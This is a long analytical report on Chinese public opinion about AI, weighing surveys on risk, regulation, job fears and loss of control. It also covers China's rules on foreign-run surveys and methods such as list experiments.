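The table is not good evidence that Chinese people are less afraid than Germans of losing control of AI (first row) or more afraid of extinction (second row). Judging by the spread of answers that Brauner and colleagues report, the margin of error on a difference in likelihood between the two countries is about 50 points, and all three likelihood differences in the table are smaller than that. The 64-point difference in how risky uncontrollable AI would be exceeds its margin of about 47 points. But with 71 statements, three or four differences on each question would exceed the margin by chance even if the two groups had identical views.

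Some of the averages are hard to take seriously. German respondents, on average, rated the risk of humanity's destruction below the midpoint of the scale, even though they were told to suppose that it happened. They may have rated it low because they thought it was unlikely.

Brauner and colleagues advise caution about individual statements and rest their main conclusions on averages across all 71, which are more reliable. The Chinese participants saw less risk than the Germans (4 against 18), more benefit (22 against 7) and more value overall (20 against −12). This matches the larger polls, but it is weak evidence about views on catastrophe, because most of the 71 statements covered more ordinary matters, such as medical diagnosis and loans.

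### Regulation and cooperation with America

Most respondents who opposed a pause in the 2023 survey by Zeng's team still wanted rules. Overall, 90.8% of respondents, and 82.7% of those who opposed the pause, supported a requirement that any large model used in social services should have a framework covering its ethics, safety and governance. People who worked on large models were the least keen on a pause, but 81.4% of them supported the requirement.

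A "framework" can mean almost anything, though, and respondents didn't have to choose between safety and speed or say what should happen to a company that broke the rules. The result shows broad approval of regulation in principle, but people who share that approval may have very different views about how dangerous AI is.

Corvino and Li's students answered similarly, with 85.3% agreeing that "AI should be regulated by the Chinese government" and only 6% disagreeing. (The summary at the top of the Jamestown article gives 31% instead, apparently because the digits before the decimal point were dropped from 85.31.) Support for regulation is also high in the US, although Corvino and Li see its combination with optimism as distinctively Chinese. In a November 2022 poll, 82% of US adults favoured government regulation of AI. Support was lower, at 55% in one poll and 70% in another, when the question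 specified a federal agency like the one that approves drugs.

The student figure is also well above the 63% of Chinese respondents in the Melbourne survey who said AI regulation was needed. The two surveys differed in both their samples and their questions. Someone satisfied with the existing rules, as most of the Melbourne survey's Chinese respondents were, might agree that the government should regulate AI but see no need for further regulation.

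Most of the students (60.7%) disagreed with the statement "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", while 25.7% agreed. (The Jamestown summary gives the first figure as 7%, apparently because of the same mistake.) A habit of agreeing with survey statements can't have produced this majority, because it would have pushed the answers toward agreement.

The result is still slightly ambiguous, since a student who thought AI would be unsafe with or without cooperation would also have disagreed. But 80% expected AI to do more good than harm, so few can have been that pessimistic. Most of those who disagreed probably did think that safety depended on the two countries working together. It is unclear what kind of cooperation they had in mind, which could have been a treaty to limit AI development, shared safety research or an end to American restrictions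 on chip exports.

### One sample, opposite headlines

The Chinese students in Corvino and Li's survey ranked AI last among threats to humanity, but they put extinction near the top of their fears about AI.

The first headline comes from a question about the most likely causes of human extinction. Respondents ranked nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics above misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what people want. The second comes from a question about which AI risks were most concerning. Surveillance and loss of privacy received the most first-place votes (26.6%), and existential risk came second, ahead of misinformation, inequality, political tension, bias and the welfare of AI systems.

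These results are compatible. A student might think nuclear war is ten times as likely as AI to wipe out humanity, and so put AI at the bottom of the first list. The same student might consider even a small chance of extinction worse than biased hiring software, and so put existential risk near the top of the second. The rankings also don't measure how worried students were, since even a student who found all the dangers of AI far-fetched had to put one of them first.

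When Corvino and Li added up the full rankings, misinformation moved ahead of existential risk, which dropped to third. Existential risk had more first-place votes than misinformation but a lower total, so the students who didn't put it first must have tended to rank it fairly low. That would fit a minority who take the danger very seriously and a larger group who don't. The split between 17% and 64% on the threat to humanity also suggests this pattern.

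The first headline would also be misleading if it implied that the students were unusual. Rethink Priorities asked Americans a nearly identical question about the causes of extinction, and AI came last in their answers too.

The students may even have been more worried than Americans about AI's effects on their daily lives. Only 49% of the students were largely unworried, compared with 72% of American adults. Some of the difference comes from the 20% of students who were neutral or unsure, but excluding them raises the unworried share only to 61%. And 31% of the students said they were worried, while at most 28% of the Americans were more than a little worried.

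Corvino and Li suggest that AI is more present in Chinese daily life, in surveillance, healthcare, transport and education. That would fit the AI risk that students most often chose first, since facial recognition cameras already monitor the streets of China's major cities.

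## Chinese surveys on jobs, privacy and everyday worries

Chinese organisations have asked about concrete harms from AI since at least 2018, and have found more worry than polls about optimism would suggest. That year the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) and the research arm of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, surveyed 8,000 people. Soo, in *The increasing use of artificial intelligence is stoking privacy concerns in China*, reports that 76.3% saw certain forms of AI as a threat to their privacy, and about a third saw AI as a threat to their jobs. The respondents also thought AI had a lot of potential, so people in China were both optimistic and worried about AI years before ChatGPT.

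Soo presented the privacy result as a challenge to the popular belief that Chinese people care little about giving up personal data. The challenge is fair, but the 76.3% figure is imprecise. It would include someone who dislikes the face scanner at her housing compound but loves her translation app, and it doesn't show whether people feared companies, fraudsters or the state. Privacy was still a leading worry six years later, when the Tsinghua and Peking University students ranked it as the top AI risk more often than any other.

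The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, asked the same questions in July 2019 and July 2023, so its surveys are some of the better evidence of change. *Cognition and Empowerment* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) compares the answers of 4,000 adult internet users in the first round and 5,000 in the second, from 20 sampled cities. It reports average agreement with each statement as a score out of 100, so a score of 48 doesn't mean that 48% of people agreed.

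| Statement | Aged 18–35, 2019 | Aged 18–35, 2023 | Over 35, 2019 | Over 35, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I am optimistic about AI | 76.5 | 64.8 | 74.3 | 64.6 |
| I worry about harm from AI | 36.1 | 48.5 | 35.3 | 45.6 |
| I am anxious that I can't keep up with technology | 42.2 | 48.2 | 46.6 | 54.7 |

The second sample was much younger than the first, but the age difference can't explain the results, because both age groups moved in the same direction. The average respondent in 2023 still leaned towards optimism. A neutral answer on a five-point scale becomes 50 or 60 under the two usual conversions, and optimism scored above 60 while worry about harm scored below 50.

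Yang and Zhang think media coverage of fraud, privacy violations and unemployment taught people about AI's dangers. When they asked about recent AI stories in 2023, 49.4% of respondents had followed the use of AI in phone scams, more than any other story. Police had just publicised a case in which the head of a Fuzhou company lost 4.3 million yuan (about $600,000) in ten minutes.

The fall in optimism seems to conflict with the Ipsos polls, in which Chinese optimism rose from 2022 onwards, but most of the fall may have come before those polls began. The academy has no figures between 2019 and 2023 to show when it happened.

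### Farmers, pensioners and people without degrees

The China Research Institute for Science Popularization, another state body, reached many people whom online panels miss. *Chinese Citizens' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses AI questions from the institute's 2024 national survey of scientific literacy. The 15,149 respondents were aged 18 to 69 and came from every mainland province. Interviewers visited 5,134 of them at home, and the rest answered online after receiving a text message.

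Less-educated people were slightly less keen on AI. Among those with no more than primary schooling, 70.2% agreed that people should make more use of AI in work and life, compared with 82.4% of university graduates. That 12-point gap is smaller than the 20-point gap assumed in the earlier example of how the missing adults might lower China's optimism. The comparison is rough, because the question is different and people with little schooling may be more likely to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out. Still, the smaller gap makes it less likely that the panel results miss a large rural population hostile to AI.

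Optimism looked much weaker when the institute asked about feelings. Only 31.6% said their hopes for AI in daily life outweighed their worries, while 48.4% said they had both equally. In the Melbourne survey, 69% said the benefits outweighed the risks. The surveys had different samples, but they also asked different questions, and someone can think a technology is useful overall while feeling as worried as hopeful about it.

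More than 40% of respondents agreed that AI would replace their present job or the one they wanted, and 42.0% were neutral. Agreement was higher in the countryside (48.7%) than in towns and cities (38.1%), and among people with at most primary schooling (47.0%) than among graduates (34.1%). Officials and civil servants, whose colleagues run the country's AI policy, were more than twice as likely to reject the idea as respondents overall (38.6% compared with fewer than 18%).

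Tang and colleagues call these answers "anxiety", but the question was about what people expected, not how worried they were. People aged 60 to 69 were the most likely to expect replacement, at 56.5%. Many people of that age have already retired, so the replacement of their old jobs wouldn't affect them.

Even among people of working age, losing a job hurts some much more than others. *Little to Lose*, a study of attitudes to automation in Chinese manufacturing, looks at migrants who work in a city without being registered as residents there. They get little or no access to local public services, are less likely to have a formal contract, and sometimes live apart from their children for years. These conditions make their jobs less painful to lose. A migrant who is quite sure that a robot will replace her might therefore worry about it less than a local coworker who is less sure.

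### Is fear for jobs growing?

The Economist's *Why China's government worries about AI* (2026) reports a state think tank's finding that the share of workers who worried that AI might replace their jobs rose by ten percentage points between 2024 and 2025. This is the most widely quoted evidence that such worry is growing, but the article doesn't name the think tank or give the sample size or exact question, and the original report doesn't seem to be publicly available. The rise is larger than chance alone would usually produce, but without details of the samples, outsiders can't tell whether the think tank surveyed similar people in both years.

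In another Chinese series, by contrast, concern about job displacement fell from 60.5% to 39.44% in 2025, according to *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?* (Wei, 2026). The most common worry, at 45.79%, was that relying too much on AI would weaken people's own abilities. Wei is a former CCTV correspondent and argues in the article that Chinese people are more positive about AI than Americans, but that is no reason to dismiss the numbers.

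S&P Global (2026), a financial data company, surveyed internet users in several countries. Tencent and Fudan University in Shanghai published a joint report in August 2026. Liu (2026) summarised it in *AI会不会抢走工作？* for the state-run China News Service, but didn't give the sample size. Sixth Tone's *Young Chinese Have Almost No Concerns About AI, Survey Finds* describes an earlier survey, in which young people were far more interested in using AI to make money and feel less lonely than in its risks.

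| When | Who answered | What they agreed with | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8,000 people | AI is a threat to my job | About a third | Soo |
| 2024 | 15,149 adults nationwide | AI will replace my job, or the one I want | Over 40% | Tang and colleagues |
| 2024 | Workers | I worry that AI might replace my job | 49% | The Economist |
| 2025 | Workers | The same | 59% | The Economist |
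| 2025 | Survey respondents | I am concerned about AI displacing jobs | 39% | Wei |
| Published June 2026 | Internet users | AI might replace my job | About half | S&P Global |
| Published August 2026 | Survey respondents | I worry that AI will take my job | 54.3% | Liu |

Nearly every row in this table has a different question and a different sample, so an apparent rise from a third to almost 60% may not reflect a change in opinion. Only the think tank's series and Wei's are possibly comparable over time, and they show opposite trends.

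One possible reason is that the think tank questioned workers, while Wei's figures may include people without jobs. Another is that Wei's respondents may have had to choose their main worries from a list. If so, adding a popular new option, such as losing one's own abilities, could reduce the share who chose jobs even if people were just as worried about losing them.

Recent events still make a rise in concern about jobs plausible. The share of Chinese industrial firms using AI models and agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025, according to the market research company IDC, cited in ABC News' *Chinese workers worry over being replaced* (2026), an Associated Press report. About 16% of young people were unemployed in the spring of 2026, according to The Economist.

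The Associated Press reporters also found people who had already lost work. Fei Zhaojun's boss asked the 40-year-old Beijing programmer whether AI could soon replace human coders. Two weeks later the company laid off Fei and about 160 colleagues. Pay for translators had fallen by more than half, and Du Qinchun, a part-time translator in Chengdu, was helping to train a translation model. Reporters seek out people with such stories, so these cases don't show how common the losses are, but they suggest that workers who told pollsters in 2026 that AI might take their jobs weren't necessarily speculating about the distant future.

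Worry about jobs has probably grown, but the published polls don't establish by how much. They show more clearly how China compares with the US. S&P Global found that about half of internet users in both countries thought AI might replace their jobs, compared with two-thirds in India and South Korea. Ipsos also got similar answers in China and the US when it asked about a rogue AI. The two countries differ widely on whether AI is good on balance, but much less when pollsters ask about a particular danger.

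### The "last bus"

Some people who expect AI to take jobs still say that it does more good than harm. The writer Zilan Qian argues in Asterisk that much of the enthusiasm is fear of being left behind, which people learned during the mass layoffs of the 1990s.

China's state enterprises had developed under central planning, and many lost money once they had to compete. In 1997 the government decided to consolidate the strategic ones and let the rest restructure, merge or collapse. By the end of 1999 more than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs. In Tiexi, an industrial district in the north-eastern city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost theirs. They lost more than a wage, because the work unit had also provided housing, medical care, pensions and childcare. Government help was often too small or never arrived.

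Other people were getting rich at the same time. The economy of the Pearl River Delta, in the south, grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001. As fortunes quickly diverged, many people decided that those who failed hadn't been skilled or determined enough, and official talk of seizing new opportunities encouraged this view. The anthropologist Xiang Biao called the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, the belief that anyone who misses the current opportunity misses everything.

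Qian sees the same rush in the craze for English around 2000, the push to learn coding in the late 2010s, and the basic AI courses that more than 250,000 people paid for in 2023. On this view, Chinese workers don't expect to be able to stop new technology, so they try to keep up with it. A person who thinks this way could sincerely agree with the Ipsos statement because she can't do without AI, or because she thinks it is good for China whatever its effect on her. One Chinese economist has compared the 1990s layoffs to major surgery that the patient needed to survive.

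Some of the 2026 evidence fits this. In the Tencent–Fudan report, 62.0% of respondents worried that people who were better at AI would replace them, a larger share than worried about AI itself. Skilled users scored 10.8 points higher than beginners on an index of anxiety, but also 20.3 points higher on confidence that they could adapt. Fei, the laid-off programmer, said "you just have to use it as everyone else is using it". When crowds queued outside Tencent's headquarters to install the AI agent OpenClaw, the Beijing analyst Poe Zhao told The Economist that the apparent enthusiasm was "closer to grassroots career anxiety".

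This evidence is inconclusive. Tencent sells AI products, so it benefits if people believe that getting better at using them is the way to keep a job. Skill and anxiety may be linked because learning about AI makes people anxious, because anxious people make themselves learn it, or because programmers have both more skill and more to fear. The Economist says the queue consisted mostly of students and pensioners, and worry about their own careers would not explain why the pensioners were there.

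The simpler explanation is that technology has improved people's lives and they expect it to keep doing so. China had no high-speed railways in 2003 and about 50,000 kilometres of them by 2025. Hundreds of millions of people went straight from cash to paying by phone, without ever owning a credit card. Xinhua offers much the same explanation, and being the official line doesn't make it wrong. Qian accepts that these gains and some of the enthusiasm are real, but she points out that people also pay by phone because they would otherwise struggle to buy anything.

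The simpler account can also explain optimism in Nigeria and India, where nobody went through China's layoffs, and it better explains why some people approve of AI but are in no hurry to use it. *Survey reveals job concerns in time of AI* (Zhou, 2026) reports that about 80% of better-off Chinese parents worried about AI's effect on their children's future employment, but only about a quarter had taken concrete action, even though these families can most easily afford to.

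The oldest respondents in Tang and colleagues' survey, who were in their sixties in 2024, were in their thirties and forties when the layoffs came. They were the most likely to expect AI to replace their jobs, but they were also much more enthusiastic about it than young adults. Among them, 34.2% strongly agreed that AI was a good thing because it helps with work and housework, compared with 19.9% of those under 30. This is the mixture of fear and approval that Qian describes. Yet only 18.5% of the older group used AI often, compared with 34.4% of the younger group. Their enthusiasm may just come from comparing today's China with the one they grew up in.

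A better test would compare the north-east, where the layoffs were concentrated, with the Pearl River Delta. If Qian is right, enthusiasm in the north-east should come with more fear of falling behind than in the delta, especially among older people. The institute could check this with its existing data, although Qian thinks the attitude has since spread nationwide, which would make the difference harder to detect.

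### Questions that would separate enthusiasm from fear

The obvious question is "Do you use AI because you like it or because you're afraid of falling behind?" It wouldn't work well, because many people would choose the more flattering answer and others do both. It would be better to ask people to rate situations that an enthusiast and a frightened person would see differently. For example:

*Imagine a new AI tool that does part of your job. From 0 to 10, how good would your working life be if nobody in your line of work had the tool? If everybody had it, including you? If everybody had it except you?*

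Two invented respondents show how this would work.

| Who has the tool | Enthusiast | Afraid of missing the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 5 |
| Everybody | 8 | 4 |
| Everybody else | 5 | 1 |

Once everybody else has the tool, both respondents gain three points by getting it too. Both would therefore install it, and both might tell Ipsos that its benefits exceed its drawbacks. But the enthusiast is three points better off than if the tool didn't exist, while the frightened respondent is one point worse off and would prefer that nobody had it. Comparing the first two rows distinguishes the two kinds of respondent. To stop people from adjusting their answers to look consistent, researchers could present each situation to a different, randomly chosen third of the sample, but they would then learn only the averages.

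A shorter question would measure some of the same things: *If AI stopped improving tomorrow, in every country, would you feel mostly relieved, mostly disappointed, or neither?* Without the words "in every country," a respondent might say "disappointed" because she pictured China falling behind America.

Pollsters could also ask about AI's benefits and harms separately for China, for people who do the respondent's kind of work, and for the respondent's own family. In Tang and colleagues' survey, 83.2% of respondents were confident about the development of AI in China, and that kind of national pride could easily influence an answer about AI in general. Someone who sees AI as painful but necessary surgery would rate its effects high for China and low for her own family, whereas someone who simply enjoys the technology should give similar ratings for both.

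Two survey questions would separate what people expect AI to do to their jobs from what they fear: *How likely is it that AI will do most of your present work within five years?* and *If that happened, how hard would it be for you to find another job as good?* A migrant factory worker and a 40-year-old programmer with a mortgage might both answer "very likely" to the first but give opposite answers to the second.

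## Why few surveys are run and fewer are published

The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Measures for the Administration of Foreign-related Investigation* (2004) prohibits foreign organisations and individuals from carrying out surveys in China themselves. They have to go through an institution with a special licence, and for most questions about public opinion that institution needs the government's approval for each project. An American university that wanted to ask 2,000 adults across China whether AI systems might someday act in ways that nobody can stop, for example, couldn't hire interviewers or advertise an online questionnaire itself.

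### What makes a survey foreign

A survey counts as foreign-related if a foreign organisation or individual commissions it, pays for it or cooperates in it. It also counts if the data or results will go to someone abroad, even if a Chinese team designed it and used only Chinese money. "Abroad" means outside the mainland's customs territory, so a university in Hong Kong should count as foreign. The measures don't mention results that anyone can download from a website, so Chinese researchers have to guess whether publishing in English could cause them trouble.

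Foreign-related market and social surveys both need a licensed institution, but only social surveys need approval for each project. A market survey collects information about the performance and prospects of goods and commercial services. A social survey is any other attempt to gather information about society through questionnaires, interviews or observation.

It is therefore easier to ask people in China whether they like AI products than whether they think AI could escape human control. This may partly explain why the best-known international figures on China are about products and services, but it can't be the main reason, because Ipsos asks the same product question in every other country it surveys.

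### Licence, questionnaire, approval

The American university would first have to find a licensed partner. To get a licence, an applicant must have completed at least three surveys in the past year or earned 300,000 yuan (about $42,000) from them. It also needs strict confidentiality procedures and no major violations in the past two years. The Chinese office of a foreign organisation can get a licence only for market research on its own goods or services.

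The government has loosened the rules on foreign ownership of survey companies. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, foreign investment in social survey businesses was once banned entirely, then allowed under certain conditions in some free-trade zones and later in all of Guangzhou. Chinese shareholders must hold at least 67% of the company, and its legal representative must be a Chinese national, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Negative lists for foreign investment access* (2024). A partly foreign-owned company still needs approval for its foreign-related social surveys.

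For a nationwide survey, the partner applies to the National Bureau of Statistics for approval. It must submit its contract with the university, the survey plan and the full questionnaire. The bureau has 20 working days to decide and can take another ten. A bureau specification from about 2023 shows that the 2004 measures still applied then, that approval is free and that the bureau makes spot checks on approved surveys. No replacement for the measures seems to have appeared since.

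The bureau can refuse a survey that "may" lead to any of a long list of results. The list ranges from fairly specific results, such as leaking state secrets or promoting a cult, to very broad ones, such as undermining social stability or harming the public interest, and its last item covers anything else that laws or state rules forbid. When the measures came out, officials said they were meant to protect national interests, including state secrets and social stability, according to *Statistics Bureau Explains Regulation of Surveys Involving Foreigners* (2004), a note from the US government's Congressional-Executive Commission on China.

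A question about losing control of AI would probably pass this test, because Xi has raised the danger himself. A question about whether the government is doing enough for people who lose their jobs to AI seems riskier. The bureau has to give the applicant its reasons for a refusal but doesn't have to publish them, so outsiders can't count the refusals or see which questions caused them. They also can't count the questions that researchers left out because they expected a refusal.

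Approval also makes it harder to write good questions. Researchers normally try out a questionnaire on a few dozen people, find out what they misunderstood and rewrite it. This step is essential for a word as ambiguous as *anquan*. But the partner may not change an approved survey without applying again, and the bureau then has another 20 working days to decide. One revision could add four weeks, or six with the extension, so a team with a deadline will be tempted to keep a faulty question.

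If the bureau approves the survey, the first page of the questionnaire must show the licence number, the name of the approving authority and the approval number. It must also state that taking part is voluntary. Before they answer, respondents therefore learn that the government has seen the questions.

### Sending the results abroad

From 1999 to 2004, Article 17 of the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Interim Measures for Administration of Foreign-related Social Survey Activities* also required a government secrecy department to clear survey results before anyone gave them to a foreigner. The 2004 measures dropped this requirement, so on paper a team with an approved survey can send its findings abroad without further approval.

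Newer laws have complicated that. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, covers information about identifiable people and generally requires their separate consent before anyone sends it abroad. The Data Security Law, from the same year, adds controls on exports of "important data", a category that the authorities define sector by sector. The first law shouldn't affect a table of national percentages, which identifies nobody, but a file of individual answers with phone numbers is much harder to send abroad.

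Even then, the formal burden on a small survey is modest. In 2024 the CAC exempted most organisations that export non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people a year from its main export procedures. A survey of 2,000 people is far below that limit, although some answers about politics might count as sensitive.

The fines for breaking survey rules are also small. An unapproved non-commercial survey can bring a fine of 500 to 1,000 yuan (about $70 to $140), and the maximum for a commercial one is 30,000 yuan. A polling company has more to fear from having a major violation on its record, which would disqualify it from a licence for two years.

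The counter-espionage law is a more serious deterrent. China widened it in 2023 to cover "all documents, data, materials and articles concerning national security and interests", according to *US consultancy Gallup withdraws from China*, The News International's reprint of a Financial Times report. Nobody outside the security services can be sure what that covers. A professor in Wuhan might reasonably think a survey about chatbots has nothing to do with national security and still decide that a foreign co-author isn't worth the risk.

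### Gallup's withdrawal

In 2023 Gallup told clients that it was closing its offices in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen after 30 years in China, and that it would move some projects abroad and cancel others. Security agents had by then raided the offices of several Western consultancies, including Bain & Company and the Mintz Group, The News International reported. Gallup's global polls had also angered the authorities by showing unfavourable attitudes towards China.

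The closure had a limited effect on polling in China. Many of Gallup's staff there were management and marketing consultants, and the company had struggled for years to do public polling because of the rules on foreign surveys. Business was also poor because the economy had slowed and Western consultancies were finding fewer clients. Gallup didn't comment. Its departure is better evidence of how risky China had become for foreign research companies than of any decision about opinion polls, let alone polls about AI.

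The Pew Research Center, another large American pollster, surveyed 37 countries in 2026, but mainland China may not have been one of them. Pew often asks people in other countries what they think of China. A headline about "views of China" from such a survey reports the opinions of people in countries like Canada or Kenya, not those of people in China.

### The routes that remain

A foreign researcher who still wants to know what people in China think about AI has four main options, each with a different weakness.

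| Route | Advantage | Cost in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed Chinese partner | Can interview people at home, in villages as well as cities | Officials see every question in advance, and revising one is slow |
| Commercial online panel | Fast, with respondents already signed up | Few farmers, pensioners or people without degrees |
| University platform | Cheap, with some check on who is answering | Only students, and only those who choose to click |
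| Chinese citizens living abroad | No fieldwork in China | Emigrants and overseas students read different news and may have left for reasons that affect their views |

The first route could produce by far the best sample. The state institute that ran the 2024 scientific literacy survey visited thousands of people at home, which no foreign team could easily do alone. But a partner like that answers to its own superiors, so it might cut a question that the statistics bureau would have approved, and the foreign researchers might never learn why.

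Running a survey through a university depends on having someone inside it. Both people who ran the student survey on advanced AI were affiliated with Peking University, according to their forum post, *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks*. The post also describes publicly accessible survey data on AI in China as relatively rare.

Combining samples helps less than it seems to, because online panels, student surveys and emigrant surveys all over-represent educated city people. Even if all three gave similar answers, that would reveal little about the views of a retired farmer in Gansu.

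### What a Tsinghua survey may ask

Chinese researchers who don't need foreign money have more freedom. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy runs an annual online survey that covers subjects as delicate as Taiwan, and it has asked about AI since 2024. *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2023) reprints the lists of threats from the first survey, run in November 2022, none of which includes AI. The next round, in *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2024), asked about the military use of AI and risks from civilian AI.

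The third round, the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), went further and had 2,000 people rate 17 possible threats to China, including "Uncontrolled General Artificial Intelligence and Super Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Reality". The fieldwork took place in July and September 2025, more than eight months after Ipsos asked about a rogue AI, so the Tsinghua result is the latest known figure on loss of control in China. It is easy to miss because it is one row of a long table and the centre's key findings don't mention it.

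| Threat to China, 2025 | High or very high | Average score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic competition with the US | 58% | 3.60 |
| False information and manipulation of opinion online | 41% | 3.21 |
| AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 34% | 3.05 |
| Uncontrolled general or super AI | 29% | 2.86 |
| Nuclear war | 24% | 2.66 |

Every row of the published table adds up to about 102.6%, which the centre doesn't explain, so the shares above are scaled down to total 100%. With the same scaling, 30% of respondents called uncontrolled AI a medium threat, 37% called it a low or very low one, and 4% weren't sure.

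Uncontrolled AI ranked 13th out of 17 by average score, but it was above nuclear war and terrorism, so its low rank may not mean indifference. The students surveyed in 2024 had ranked nuclear war above AI, but they were ranking causes of human extinction. The 2025 respondents were rating threats to China, and may have rated nuclear war low because they thought it unlikely.

The item is also ambiguous. Respondents might rate it high because they fear that people will lose control of AI or that another country will build superhuman AI first, or rate it low because they think such systems are a century away. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that the idea of losing control of AI is unknown in China or that researchers aren't allowed to ask about it.

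The sample is unrepresentative in ways common to online surveys. The centre set quotas for sex, age, region and urban or rural residence, but in the 2024 round about 85% of respondents had a university or vocational college degree. About 21% were Communist Party members, compared with roughly 9% of Chinese adults. If Party members follow official statements more closely than others do, they may be more familiar with official warnings about AI.

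The centre has included uncontrolled AI in a list of threats to China, next to foreign trade barriers and border disputes. But it has either not asked how well the government is handling AI or not published the question. One of its two stated objectives is to explain China's ideas and policy positions to the world, and a question that invited criticism of those policies would not serve that objective well.

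The 2025 survey shows that Chinese researchers can run fairly sophisticated experiments. The centre divided respondents into four groups, gave three of them news reports with different tones, and then asked everyone about the United States. People who had read negative reports rated the country at 35 out of 100, compared with 50 for those who had read neutral reports and 41 for those who had read nothing. The centre, which also researches AI governance, could use the same method to measure how far an article about loss of control changes people's views of AI.

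### Data that stay inside the government

Some data on Chinese opinion have never been collected, and officials keep other data unpublished. When data are missing, outsiders can't tell which of these is the reason.

The party-state gathers a lot of information about what people think. Statistics bureaus run telephone polls on public services and local conditions, using the number 12340. Government offices also buy reports on *yuqing* (舆情), or public sentiment, from state media and private companies that monitor social media. Most of this work is for officials, and the public sees little of it.

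For example, a state think tank's figures on job worries reached The Economist. Officials could presumably read the full report and learn which workers had become more worried, but researchers outside government might not even know the think tank's name.

Pollsters can also withhold results. In July 2023 a Hong Kong polling group said it would stop publishing responses on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown and Taiwan's independence, according to AFP's *Hong Kong pollster to stop releasing surveys on Tiananmen, Taiwan* (2023). Hong Kong has its own legal system, and AI isn't a comparable taboo, so the case shows only that political pressure can affect publication as well as fieldwork.

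Monitoring social media is also a poor substitute for a poll. It can show officials that complaints about driverless taxis in Wuhan have tripled in a week, but not whether 5% or 50% of the city shares them. Ten thousand angry posts might come from ten thousand people or from a few hundred who post repeatedly. People who never post about AI don't appear, whether they are content, afraid to complain or busy.

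Officials probably know much more than outsiders about public fear of unemployment, because they watch for unrest and have good reason to measure that fear. But they may know little more than outsiders about public fear of losing control of AI, because few people are likely to complain to a city hotline about superintelligence and a local official has little use for a poll on it.

### Politics or lack of interest?

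Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, concluded in October 2023 that data on how the Chinese public saw frontier AI was significantly lacking. Existing surveys were out of date, had too few participants and often asked imprecise questions. The next edition of Concordia's report, *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024), found only one relevant new poll in six months and judged that no existing poll had a fully representative sample.

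That new poll came from The Paper, a state-backed news outlet, in March 2024. Of its respondents, 63% agreed that AI's continued development might lead to loss of control. Zhou, Ng and Tse objected that the poll left "loss of control" undefined and that more than two-thirds of the respondents were under 35. The result may not be far from the Tsinghua survey's. People need little concern to agree that something "might" happen, and the Tsinghua figure rises from 29% to 59% if it includes respondents who saw uncontrolled AI as a medium threat.

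Concordia's judgement is now partly out of date. The 2024 scientific literacy survey has since given a much better picture of general attitudes to AI, including in the countryside. The judgement still seems fair on loss of control, where the only new evidence is one ambiguous row in an online survey.

Political restrictions explain some of this gap. A foreign university has to find a licensed partner, submit its questions and worry about the espionage law, and many will decide to study another country. But the party-state is probably not suppressing questions about loss of control in particular, since a state-backed news outlet and one of the country's leading universities have published answers to them. Ipsos, a French company, has also asked about it.

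Existing surveys include far more questions about jobs than about extinction, which is also hard to explain by politics alone. Fear of unemployment is more awkward for the Party than fear of extinction, because laid-off workers can protest, while people have little reason yet to protest about a hypothetical superintelligence. If political sensitivity decided what pollsters could ask, questions about jobs should be the rarer ones.

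The interests of the organisations that run or fund surveys explain this better. Employers, AI companies and officials want to know about jobs, and they can pay for surveys. In the United States, much of the early polling on extinction and pauses followed the 2023 open letter, and some of it came from organisations that already cared about such risks. China has few organisations like that. In 2024 Concordia described itself as the country's only social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance. The Tsinghua centre asked about uncontrolled AI when it was already researching AI governance, which suggests that interest matters at least as much as permission.

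Political controls also contribute to the lack of funding. American and European foundations that worry about AI could afford a good Chinese survey, which might cost less than one researcher's annual salary. But their money would make the survey foreign-related, so it would need a licensed partner and official approval. The rules therefore cut off the funders most likely to be interested, even without a ban on the subject.

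Political control probably affects whether survey results are published more than whether surveys are run. A state body can ask workers about AI and jobs, find that their fears are growing, and withhold the details. Questions about extinction seem to be rarely asked in the first place, because hardly anyone in China who could ask them has wanted to. A Chinese university could fill much of that gap by funding one properly sampled survey itself.

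## Whether respondents say what they think

Even a perfectly sampled survey would mislead if many respondents hid their views. Preference falsification means stating a view other than one's own because of social or political pressure. Suppose an accountant in Xi'an privately thinks AI will do China more harm than good, but tells a pollster the opposite because that seems the safe answer. Her colleague gives the same answer because years of cheerful news have convinced him. The poll would count both as optimists, but only the accountant is falsifying her preference. Her colleague is sincere, even though the state helped form his opinion.

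Some people may give the approved answer out of habit rather than fear. *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (Truex, 2025) quotes the scholar Yasheng Huang, who has found that Chinese respondents sometimes treat a questionnaire like a school exam and try to guess the standard answer. Truex has never heard of anyone in China getting into trouble over a survey answer, but people who click on a stranger's link can't be sure who will read their replies.

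Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that a respondent answers a sensitive question insincerely only if four conditions hold. She has somebody in mind who might care what she says, such as the interviewer, her family or the state. She thinks they could find out her answer, and she thinks she knows which answer they want. She also expects a different answer to have bad consequences for her, such as embarrassment or arrest.

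### How a list experiment works

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without any respondent revealing their own. In an invented example, researchers suspect that people exaggerate when asked directly whether AI is good for China. They divide 1,000 respondents at random into two groups, show each group a list, and ask how many of the items are good for the country, but not which ones.

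| Group | List | Average number chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 500 people | High-speed railways, short-video apps, electric scooters, online gambling | 2.1 |
| 500 other people | The same four items, plus AI | 2.8 |

Because people were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should like the four original items about equally. The difference of 0.7 must then come from the AI item, so the researchers estimate that 70% of people think AI is good for China. If 80% say so when asked directly, the direct question seems to overstate approval by 10 points.

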